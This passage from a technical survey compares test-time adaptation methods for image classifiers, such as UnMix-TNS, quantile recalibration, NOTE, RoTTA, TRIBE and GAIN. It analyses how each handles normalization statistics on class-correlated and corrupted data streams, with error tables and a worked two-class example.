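| α-BN | 56.9% | 57.0% | 24.6% |
| Robust BN | 56.7% | 62.2% | 36.7% |
| Instance-aware BN | 56.6% | 66.2% | not reported |
| UnMix-TNS | 45.6% | 45.5% | 17.0% |

Averaged over three benchmarks of corrupted images, α-BN, robust BN and instance-aware BN beat the unadapted model by less than a point. The margin is small partly because gains and losses on different benchmarks cancel out. Instance-aware BN, for example, was 14 points better than the unadapted model on CIFAR10-C but worse on the other two benchmarks. The comparison uses standard pre-trained networks, so the instance-aware layer probably ran without the training it was designed for, and these results may understate its performance.

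UnMix-TNS is the only layer with a clear gain, 11.7 points over the source model. It matched the source model on DomainNet-126 and added 3.8 points of error on clean images. In experiments with milder alterations, it raised the source model's error from 7.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR10 images with altered colors, but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.0% when the images were also randomly converted to grayscale and blurred.

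The gains were smaller on video, where the correlation is natural. On ImageNet-VID-C, a set of video frames with added noise, rain or snow, the error was 70.4% for the source model, 92.0% with test-batch statistics, 74.4% with α-BN and 68.6% with UnMix-TNS. On LaSOT-C, a second video set with the same corruptions, the error was 81.7% for the source model and 81.1% with UnMix-TNS. UnMix-TNS did slightly worse than the source model on snow in both sets.

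These results also depended on choosing $K$ for each kind of stream, and an operator without labels has no direct way to tune it. Tomar and colleagues raised $K$ from the usual 16 to 256 for video. Raising it above 16 increased the error on CIFAR10-C but made little difference on CIFAR100-C.

The benefit of UnMix-TNS also depends on layer depth. In tests that replaced only some of the BN layers in a CIFAR10-C network, UnMix-TNS was essential in the early and middle layers, but the deepest layers did better with source statistics. This agrees with the channel-selective approach and suggests that even 16 components don't fully separate class from domain in the late layers.

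Other experiments with source models of the same accuracy give a rough estimate of how much error UnMix-TNS adds on i.i.d. streams. With test-batch statistics, Sójka and colleagues' figures imply 20.9% error on shuffled CIFAR10-C, and Zhao and colleagues' imply 35.7% on CIFAR100-C. UnMix-TNS had 27.0% and 39.2% on its correlated streams, so if it performs similarly on i.i.d. streams, its error there is a few points higher than with test-batch statistics. The gap could be larger, since adding UnMix-TNS to ROID lowered accuracy by about seven points on the shuffled, mixed-domain batches of 2026. UnMix-TNS adds only 0.15 milliseconds of computing time per image.

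### Losses that pull the features toward the source

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, leave the normalization statistics almost fixed and adjust the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead. (This is a different group from the one behind Tent.) Before deployment, they record the average mean $m_c^S$ and variance $v_c^S$ of each channel's output on the training data. During use, they measure the same quantities on the test batch and take gradient steps to reduce the difference:

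$$\mathcal L = \frac1C\sum_{c}\left(\left|m_c^T-m_c^S\right| + \left|v_c^T-v_c^S\right|\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of channels. The BN layers normalize with a blend of the source statistics and those of the first test batch, which gives the optimization a better starting point. Since the loss doesn't use predictions, it avoids the feedback loop of pseudo-labels.

The two-class example casts doubt on the argument for the method, which is that successive batches don't pull the parameters in conflicting directions because they all share one target, the source distribution. With source statistics, a batch containing only class A has an average output of 0.71, while the recorded source average is 0. The loss therefore lowers $\beta$ until the average output is 0, which moves the decision threshold to 1, where test-batch statistics would also put it. A batch containing only class B raises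 $\beta$ instead.

The conflict therefore remains, and small steps probably protect against it by averaging the opposing pulls, much as a running average does. If so, a long enough run of one class would still hurt performance. The published streams did not reach that point, since performance stayed steady as the Dirichlet parameter $\delta$ fell.

On correlated streams, the alignment loss alone gave 28.1% error on CIFAR10-C, 35.8% on CIFAR100-C and 70.1% on ImageNet-C sorted by class, against 43.5%, 46.5% and 82.0% for the source model. Adding entropy minimization on confident predictions lowered the alignment loss's errors to 24.3%, 31.6% and 64.8%. Entropy minimization alone, with test-batch statistics, did worse than the source model, so the alignment loss seems to prevent that degradation on these streams.

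Wang and colleagues found that the combined method performed similarly on shuffled and correlated streams. This implies a loss of three or four points on CIFAR10-C, compared with the shuffled test-batch figure of 20.9%, and a gain of about four points on CIFAR100-C, compared with 35.7%. The entropy term accounts for the gain on CIFAR100-C.

For streams that change domain, the method resets its parameters when the recent average of the loss exceeds the long-term average by a set factor. On a stream of 750,000 ImageNet-C images with correlated classes, the method's error was 68.6%, compared with 82.0% for the source model and 95.8% for test-batch statistics.

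Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient Practical Test-Time Adaptation*, apply the pull to the normalization statistics themselves. Their method, ResiTTA, keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ and reduces the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves, one with these statistics and one with the source's. The distance simplifies to $(m-\mu_s)^2+(s-\sigma_s)^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the mean gives

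$$m \leftarrow m - 2\eta\,(m-\mu_s) = (1-2\eta)\,m + 2\eta\,\mu_s$$

This is source-test mixing in another form. The running average gives each new batch a weight of 0.05. If the pull follows each update once, the mean settles at a blend in which the source has the share

$$\frac{2\eta}{1-0.95\,(1-2\eta)}$$

The table puts this share beside the errors for each value of $\eta$ on correlated streams.

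| $\eta$ | Source's share of the mean | CIFAR10-C error | CIFAR100-C error | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 23.0% | 34.1% | 73.5% |
| 0.005 | 17% | 22.7% | 33.8% | 72.0% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 22.4% | 33.5% | 70.6% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 25.6% | 33.9% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 30.6% | 35.8% | 68.4% |

The best share for the source statistics was 29% on the CIFAR benchmarks and 69% on ImageNet-C, where the classes arrived in sorted order. This fits the earlier result that a stream with long runs and many classes needs more weight on the source. All these runs drew their updates from a memory balanced by predicted class, so the table shows what the pull toward the source adds to a method that already limits class skew.

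On CIFAR100-C, replacing the layer with robust BN, which has no pull toward the source, raised the error from 33.5% to 35.4%. But the table lists an error of 34.1% for a pull that gives the source only 4% of the weight. Most of the 1.9-point difference may therefore come from something other than the strength of the pull, such as variation between runs.

The formula implies that the pull raises error on an i.i.d. stream, because it leaves the same share of the domain shift uncorrected however long the stream lasts. In the two-class example with fog that adds 2, leaving 29% of the shift uncorrected gives 19.7% error, compared with 15.9% for a running average without the pull. The ResiTTA experiments cover only correlated streams, so they don't measure this increase.

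### Quantile recalibration

A mean and a variance can't describe a lopsided or two-peaked distribution fully. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, match the whole distribution of each channel. They pass 10,000 training images through the network and store the percentiles $p_0^S,\dots,p_{100}^S$ of the values that leave each normalization layer. For a test batch, they compute the percentiles $p_j^T$ in the same way and move each value $x$ that lies between $p_j^T$ and $p_{j+1}^T$ to

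$$x' = p_j^S + \frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\left(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\right)$$

A value at the batch's 30th percentile thus becomes the value at the 30th percentile of the training data.

For a network with one hidden layer, matching exact percentiles provably undoes any corruption that acts on each channel as a strictly increasing function. Matching the mean and variance does so only when the function is a straight line. The proof treats the test values as a distorted copy of the source values, so it also assumes that the class mix is unchanged.

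When the class mix changes, matching more of the distribution can increase the error. In the two-class example with a batch that is 90% A, exact percentile matching puts the threshold at the batch median, 0.87, so exactly half of the predictions are A. The error is 40.6%, compared with 38.2% for test-batch statistics and 15.9% for source statistics.

The main experiments vary the corruption, severity, batch size and architecture, but not the order of the classes. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with batches of 128, averaged over 19 corruptions. (The paper uses "TTN" for plain test-batch statistics, not for the 2023 method with channel weights.)

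| Network | Unadapted | Test-batch statistics | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with BN | 19.4% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 with GN | 32.6% | not applicable | 36.2% |
| ViT-Base with LN, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 40.6% | not applicable | 45.6% |
| ViT-Base with LN, trained from scratch | 24.6% | not applicable | 29.0% |

Most of the BN network's gain comes from simply refreshing the statistics, and the percentiles add 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, recalibration was 0.7 points less accurate than test-batch statistics with batches of 128 and 0.5 points more accurate with batches of 512. So on i.i.d. streams with large batches, recalibration loses almost no accuracy compared with test-batch statistics.

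Small batches rarely contain the extreme values, so their minimum and maximum are poor estimates. Mehrbod and colleagues replaced the stored extremes with the average minimum and maximum over 1,000 samples of 100 values. With batches of 128, this raised the BN network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8% to 33.7%.

Quantile recalibration makes the outputs of GN and LN networks depend on the batch's percentiles. This corrects for fog but also makes the networks sensitive to class skew, which would not otherwise affect them.

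## Balancing the statistics with predicted labels

Given the class of every test image, a system could correct for a skewed stream by computing the mean and variance from equal numbers of images per class. In the two-class example, a set that is half A and half B has the correct mean of 0 and variance of 2, which includes the between-class variance that a running average of one-class batches misses.

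A deployed system has no labels, so some methods use its predictions to keep a small, balanced memory of past images. Others store no images and track a separate mean and variance for each predicted class.

### Prediction-balanced reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling draws a uniform random sample from a stream of unknown length. Once all $m$ storage slots are full, the $n$-th item replaces a randomly chosen stored item with probability $m/n$. An earlier item was in storage with probability $m/(n-1)$ and is kept with probability $1-1/n$, so it is still in storage with probability $m/n$. Every item seen so far is therefore equally likely to be in storage.

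NOTE, the 2022 method of Gong and colleagues, adds predicted classes to this scheme. It stores 64 images with their predicted labels. For each class $c$, it also tracks the number of stored images $m_c$ and the number of images $n_c$ that the model has ever assigned to the class. When the model assigns a new image to class $c$, the method does the following:

1. It raises $n_c$ by one.
2. If the memory has a free slot, it stores the image.
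3. If the memory is full and $c$ is not among the classes with the most stored images, the new image replaces a random image from one of those largest classes.
4. If $c$ is among the largest classes, the new image replaces a random stored image of class $c$ with probability $m_c/n_c$.

Suppose the stream opens with 64 cats, which fill the memory. Each of the next 32 dogs replaces a cat, so the memory then holds 32 of each. From then on, a new dog can only replace another dog, however long the run lasts.

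After every 64 test images, NOTE computes the memory's mean and variance and mixes them into running averages with weight 0.01. Instance-aware BN then compares each test image with these averages instead of the source statistics. The half-life is 69 updates, or about 4,400 images, so the source statistics still have 21% of the weight after a full CIFAR corruption of 10,000 images. NOTE also takes one entropy-minimization step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ with the same 64 stored images. (The printed update multiplies the memory's mean by 64/63 as well as its variance. Only the variance needs that small-sample correction.)

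The table gives the error at severity 5 when Gong and colleagues used the parts separately and together.

| Version | CIFAR10-C, correlated | CIFAR10-C, shuffled | CIFAR100-C, correlated | CIFAR100-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Instance-aware BN alone | 24.6% | 24.6% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Balanced memory with ordinary BN | 27.5% | 25.8% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
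| Instance-aware BN with plain reservoir sampling | 20.5% | 20.7% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Instance-aware BN with balanced memory | 21.1% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 46.4% |

The memory alone removes most of the effect of class order. On correlated CIFAR10-C, test-batch statistics gave 73.4% error, while the memory with ordinary BN gave 27.5%, within two points of its result on the shuffled stream.

Balancing with predicted labels helps surprisingly little. Plain reservoir sampling, which ignores the labels, did as well as balanced sampling on correlated CIFAR10-C (the 0.6-point difference is within the variation between runs) and only 1.2 points worse on CIFAR100-C. The classes in these streams are balanced overall, so a uniform sample of the past is already roughly balanced. Predicted labels should matter more when the whole stream is skewed.

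On the natural streams, the full method lowered error from 62.6% to 51.0% on HARTH and from 50.2% to 45.4% on ExtraSensory. The drop on KITTI, from 12.3% to 10.9%, is smaller than the variation between runs. A memory can also reduce accuracy on shuffled data. When Gong and colleagues adapted directly on the shuffled test batches, with a learning rate ten times as high, error on CIFAR100-C fell from 46.4% to 41.0%.

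### RoTTA's memory and robust BN

A uniform sample of the past suits a fixed domain but becomes a burden when the domain changes. After 15 corruptions of equal length, only about a fifteenth of such a sample shows the current one. RoTTA, the 2023 method of Yuan and colleagues, therefore prefers recent images. It also prefers images with confident predictions. Each stored image has the score

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}} + \frac{U}{\ln C}$$

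where $A$ is its age, counted in test images, $N=64$ is the size of the memory, $U$ is the entropy of the prediction when the image arrived, and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score marks an image for removal.

Each class has a quota of $N/C$ images in the memory. If the predicted class of a new image is below its quota and the memory has room, the image is added. If the class is below its quota but the memory is full, the new image is compared with the highest-scoring image of the most numerous class. If the class has reached its quota, the new image is compared with the highest-scoring image of its own class. In both cases, the image with the lower score is kept in the memory and the other is discarded.

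The age term rises from 0.5 for a new image to 0.73 after 64 images and never exceeds 1, so confidence can outweigh age. With ten classes, a new image that the model gives a 90% probability of "cat", with the rest divided equally, scores 0.74. An image that the model labeled "cat" with complete certainty 64 images ago scores 0.73, so it keeps its place.

Robust BN keeps running averages that start from the source statistics, and updates them with the mean and variance of the whole memory, using $\alpha=0.05$. The network normalizes all test images with these averages, so a skewed batch affects predictions only through the memory. At one update per 64 images, the half-life is about 860 images, a fifth of NOTE's.

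Without robust BN, RoTTA's error on correlated CIFAR10-C rose from 25.2% to 75.4%. Removing the memory instead, so that both robust BN and the gradient steps used the raw test batches, raised it to 47.1%, above the unadapted model's 43.5%. On CIFAR100-C, removing the memory raised the error from 35.0% to 46.3%. In *BP-TTA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the full method and got 24.9% on CIFAR10-C and 38.5% on CIFAR100-C, with a different order of corruptions and more strongly correlated classes on the second benchmark.

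Removing the memory changes both the statistics and the training images. A separate 2023 test suggests that the statistics cause most of the added error. When robust BN ran on the raw stream without gradient updates, its error on CIFAR10-C was 46.3%, nearly the same as RoTTA's error without the memory.

### A mean and variance for each class

That test comes from Su, Xu and Jia (2023), in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, who proposed a method called TRIBE. (This is a different group from the one whose rule chooses $\alpha$ from the number of classes.) TRIBE's balanced BN layer stores no images. It keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for each of the $K$ classes and updates them only with images that the model assigns to class $k$:

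$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \eta\sum_{b:\,\hat y_b=k}\left(\tilde\mu_b-\mu_k\right)$$

Here $\tilde\mu_b$ is the channel's mean over image $b$, $\hat y_b$ is the predicted class, and $\eta$ is the step size. The variances follow a similar rule. The layer then normalizes every image with

$$\mu = \frac1K\sum_k\mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1K\sum_k\left[\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right]$$

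This is the formula for the statistics of a mixture, with the actual class shares replaced by equal ones. In the two-class example with correct labels, it gives mean 0 and variance 2 whether the stream is half A or 90% A, whereas a plain running average changes with the class shares.

The step size, $0.0005K$, grows with the number of classes $K$ because each class then receives fewer images. As written, the update adds up the steps of all the images in a batch. With 100 classes, about 20 images assigned to one class move its mean all the way to their average, and more would overshoot it. A correlated stream can easily produce such a batch.

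When predictions are unreliable, TRIBE moves the class means partly together. It multiplies each class's step by $1-g$ and adds $g$ times the average step over all classes ($g$ is written $\gamma$ in the paper). At $g=0$, the classes are fully separate. If all class means start at the source mean, $g=1$ keeps them equal and the layer becomes robust BN. Su and colleagues used $g=0$ for CIFAR10-C, 0.1 for CIFAR100-C because it has many classes, and 0.5 for ImageNet-C because the predictions there are poor. Without labels, an operator would have to guess how poor the predictions are when choosing $g$.

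They compared normalization layers without gradient updates on correlated CIFAR10-C streams that also had a lasting class imbalance. The table gives the error over all images for different size ratios between the most and least common classes.

| Normalization | Balanced | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 43.5% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Instance-aware BN | 27.3% | 31.7% | 38.2% | 40.0% |
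| Robust BN, α = 0.05 | 46.3% | 39.5% | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Robust BN, α = 0.005 | 29.5% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Balanced BN | 24.7% | 30.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

A longer memory lowered robust BN's error by 17 points on the balanced stream. It gave no benefit at class imbalances of 100 to 1 and 200 to 1, as one would expect if the average has converged to the wrong class mix. At those ratios, balanced BN's error was 15 to 16 points lower than robust BN's. The advantage almost vanished with 100 classes. On CIFAR100-C at 100 to 1, the error was 39.6% with balanced BN and 40.5% with robust BN.

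The errors in the table also rise because of which classes are common. Instance-aware BN on its own treats each image separately, so class shares can change its average error only by giving some classes more weight. Its error rose, so the common classes in this test must have been hard for it. NOTE's error also rose, from 31.1% on the balanced stream to 45.5% at an imbalance of 200 to 1, when the same classes stayed common throughout, but it was 29.7% when the common classes changed after every corruption.

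Self-training on pseudo-labels made the model worse even with balanced BN statistics. On CIFAR10-C with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, adding self-training to balanced BN raised the error over all images from 29.0% to 36.6%, and the error averaged over classes from 26.4% to 65.9%. TRIBE adds an anchor, a copy of the source network with frozen weights and its own balanced BN layers, and penalizes predictions that move away from the anchor's. This lowered the two errors to 19.5% and 24.7%.

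In *pFedBBN*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) applied the same class-wise formulas to federated learning, in which many devices improve a model without exchanging their data. They simulated ten devices, each with its own CIFAR10-C stream and batches of 200. The table gives accuracy, and the last column shows the results when the devices average their models.

| Class mix on each device | Source model | Tent | Balanced BN, alone | Balanced BN, averaged across devices |
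|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 56.5% | 81.1% | 72.3% | 72.6% |
| $\delta=0.1$ | 56.1% | 31.2% | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| $\delta=0.01$ | 58.6% | 25.0% | 52.3% | 69.0% |
| $\delta=0.005$ | 58.3% | 24.0% | 56.9% | 68.5% |

Balanced BN beat Tent by a wide margin on skewed streams but lost to it by nine points on shuffled ones. On the two most skewed streams, a device working alone did worse than the unadapted model. A plausible reason is that such a device almost never sees some classes, so the means and variances for those classes still describe the old domain. Averaging across devices would then help because other devices have seen those classes.

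### How a wrong label reaches the statistics

All these methods sort images by predicted class, but the predictions depend on the statistics the methods are meant to correct. Suppose RoTTA's memory holds six dog images when a run of 500 cat images begins, and the model misclassifies 10% of the cats as dogs.

The first mislabelled cat has age 0 and, if the model is confident, a score near 0.5. The stored dogs are older and score higher, so the cat replaces one of them. This one wrong label has little effect on the statistics, because at the next update the memory's mean moves by only 1/64 of the difference between the two images, and the running mean by 1/20 of that.

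But the model labels 50 cats "dog" during this run, and no real dogs arrive to displace them, so all six dog slots probably hold cats before the run ends. The memory then contains about twice its share of cats and no dogs, although its predicted labels are perfectly balanced. NOTE's reservoir would resist this better. If the model had labelled 500 images "dog" before the run, the 50 mislabelled cats would fill roughly a tenth of the dog slots. However, NOTE keeps older images, so it is slower than RoTTA to forget both an absent class and an old domain.

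Label errors distort class-wise statistics most for rare classes. In the two-class example, suppose 90% of the stream is A and the model mislabels 10% of each class at random. Of 100 images, the model labels 81 As and one B as A, and nine As and nine Bs as B. Half of the images labelled B are really As, so the running mean of class B settles at 0 instead of −1. The balanced mean becomes 0.49 instead of 0, and the error is 28.1%, compared with 15.9% for correct statistics and 38.2% for test-batch statistics.

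The shifted mean then produces more wrong labels. In the extreme case where the labels depend only on this channel, even without any gradient step the balanced mean keeps rising until it reaches 0.66, and the error reaches 33.6%. A real network uses many channels to predict labels, so its labels should be better and this feedback weaker, but most of the gain from balancing depends on accurate labels for the rarest classes.

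### NOTE under changing corruptions

Yuan and colleagues ran NOTE on a correlated CIFAR100-C stream through 15 corruptions without a reset. Its error was 45.7% on the first corruption, 63.5% on the eighth, brightness, and 98.2% on the last, impulse noise. The unadapted model's error on impulse noise was 39.4%. Over ten orders of the corruptions, NOTE's error averaged 76.1%, compared with 52.9% for test-batch statistics.

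NOTE's near-total collapse can't be attributed to its memory alone, because NOTE also updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by entropy minimization. When entropy minimization replaced RoTTA's cautious training, RoTTA's error rose to 95.0% on the same benchmark. Running averages are a less likely cause of the collapse because they stay bounded.

The test also put NOTE at a disadvantage. NOTE's designers train the network with instance-aware BN, but Yuan and colleagues used a standard pre-trained network. This probably explains why NOTE did worse than the unadapted model (30.8% error) from the first corruption onward. NOTE's memory also has only 64 slots, too few to cover 100 classes. On CIFAR10-C, which has ten classes, NOTE averaged 31.1% error in the same experiment and did not collapse. Running NOTE without the gradient steps would show how much of the CIFAR100-C failure comes from the statistics.

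The problem recurred in Su and colleagues' 2023 runs on a correlated ImageNet-C stream, where NOTE averaged 91.4% error, compared with 82.0% for the unadapted model and 66.9% for RoTTA.

### Fresher batches and reliability weights

RoTTA gives older stored images less weight in its training loss. A new image has weight 0.5, and one that is 64 images old has weight 0.27. But RoTTA weights all stored images equally when computing the mean and variance.

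Huang and colleagues criticize RoTTA because its batches come entirely from memory and therefore lag behind the current domain. Their method, BP-TTA, starts from the current test batch. It keeps only the most confident images of overrepresented classes and adds images of the other classes from a memory sorted by predicted class. They tested both methods on correlated ImageNet-C streams, splitting each corruption into more segments to make the domain change more often. When the number of segments increased from one to eight, RoTTA's error rose from 68.6% to 78.6%, and BP-TTA's from 66.8% to 74.9%. Both still beat the unadapted model's 81.9%, but BP-TTA's fresher batches only reduced the increase in error from 10.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

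Balanced batches alone gave a higher error than RoTTA on CIFAR10-C (25.6% against 24.9%). BP-TTA lowered the error to 21.8% by adding a loss that pulls each image's features toward a running average for its predicted class. Without balanced batches, that loss gave 50.9% error, worse than no adaptation. Hwang and colleagues point out that choosing images by confidence can admit predictions that are confident but wrong.

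GAIN, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not Every Correction Helps*, limits the effect of each label by predicting every batch with statistics from earlier batches only. The new predictions change the statistics from the next batch on, so a wrong label can't affect the prediction for the same image. NOTE and RoTTA also predict an image's label before they store the image, so this rule only delays the feedback from wrong labels to later predictions.

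GAIN's other safeguard is a reliability weight, which is the probability that the frozen source model gives to the adapted model's prediction. Each image's contribution to a class is this weight times the adapted model's probability for that class. If the adapted model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and the source model gives it 0.1, the image adds 0.08 to the evidence for dogs instead of 0.8. This reduces the influence of labels that only the adapted model supports, but it doesn't guard against mistakes that both models make, such as classifying a cat in fog as a dog.

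On ImageNet-C, GAIN reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the source model, and stayed between 62.5% and 62.6% from the second to the tenth pass through the corruptions. The corruptions varied in these streams, and the network was a vision transformer whose class statistics describe the final features, so it remains unclear whether the weights would stabilize BN layers on a class-correlated stream.

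### When the stream really is unbalanced

Normalization statistics should reflect the class mix of the training set. Equal class weights therefore suit a model trained on balanced data, even when 90% of the test images are cats. If 90% of the training images were cats, the layer should instead weight each class by its share of the training set, which none of the formulas above does.

Even with balanced statistics, a model should predict mostly cats on a stream of mostly cats. GAIN balances the predictions by lowering the prior probability of a class the more often the model has predicted it. This counteracts drift toward one class, but it also works against a class that really is common.

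Amar and Lindenbaum measured this trade-off in 2026 on ImageNet-C streams in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. The favored classes changed with each corruption. They adapted a vision transformer with their method, SCALAR, pushing the training targets toward either equal class totals or the true class shares. The table gives the mean error over three runs at three adaptation speeds.

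| Speed | No balancing | Equal totals | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, the model without balancing collapsed in two of three runs, and balancing toward equal totals prevented this even though that was the wrong target. At low speed, adaptation was already stable, and equal totals raised the error by 1.6 points. The true shares were better than equal totals at every speed, by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but in this experiment they came from the labels. An operator would have to estimate them from predictions, and skewed batch statistics can make the predictions look almost balanced.
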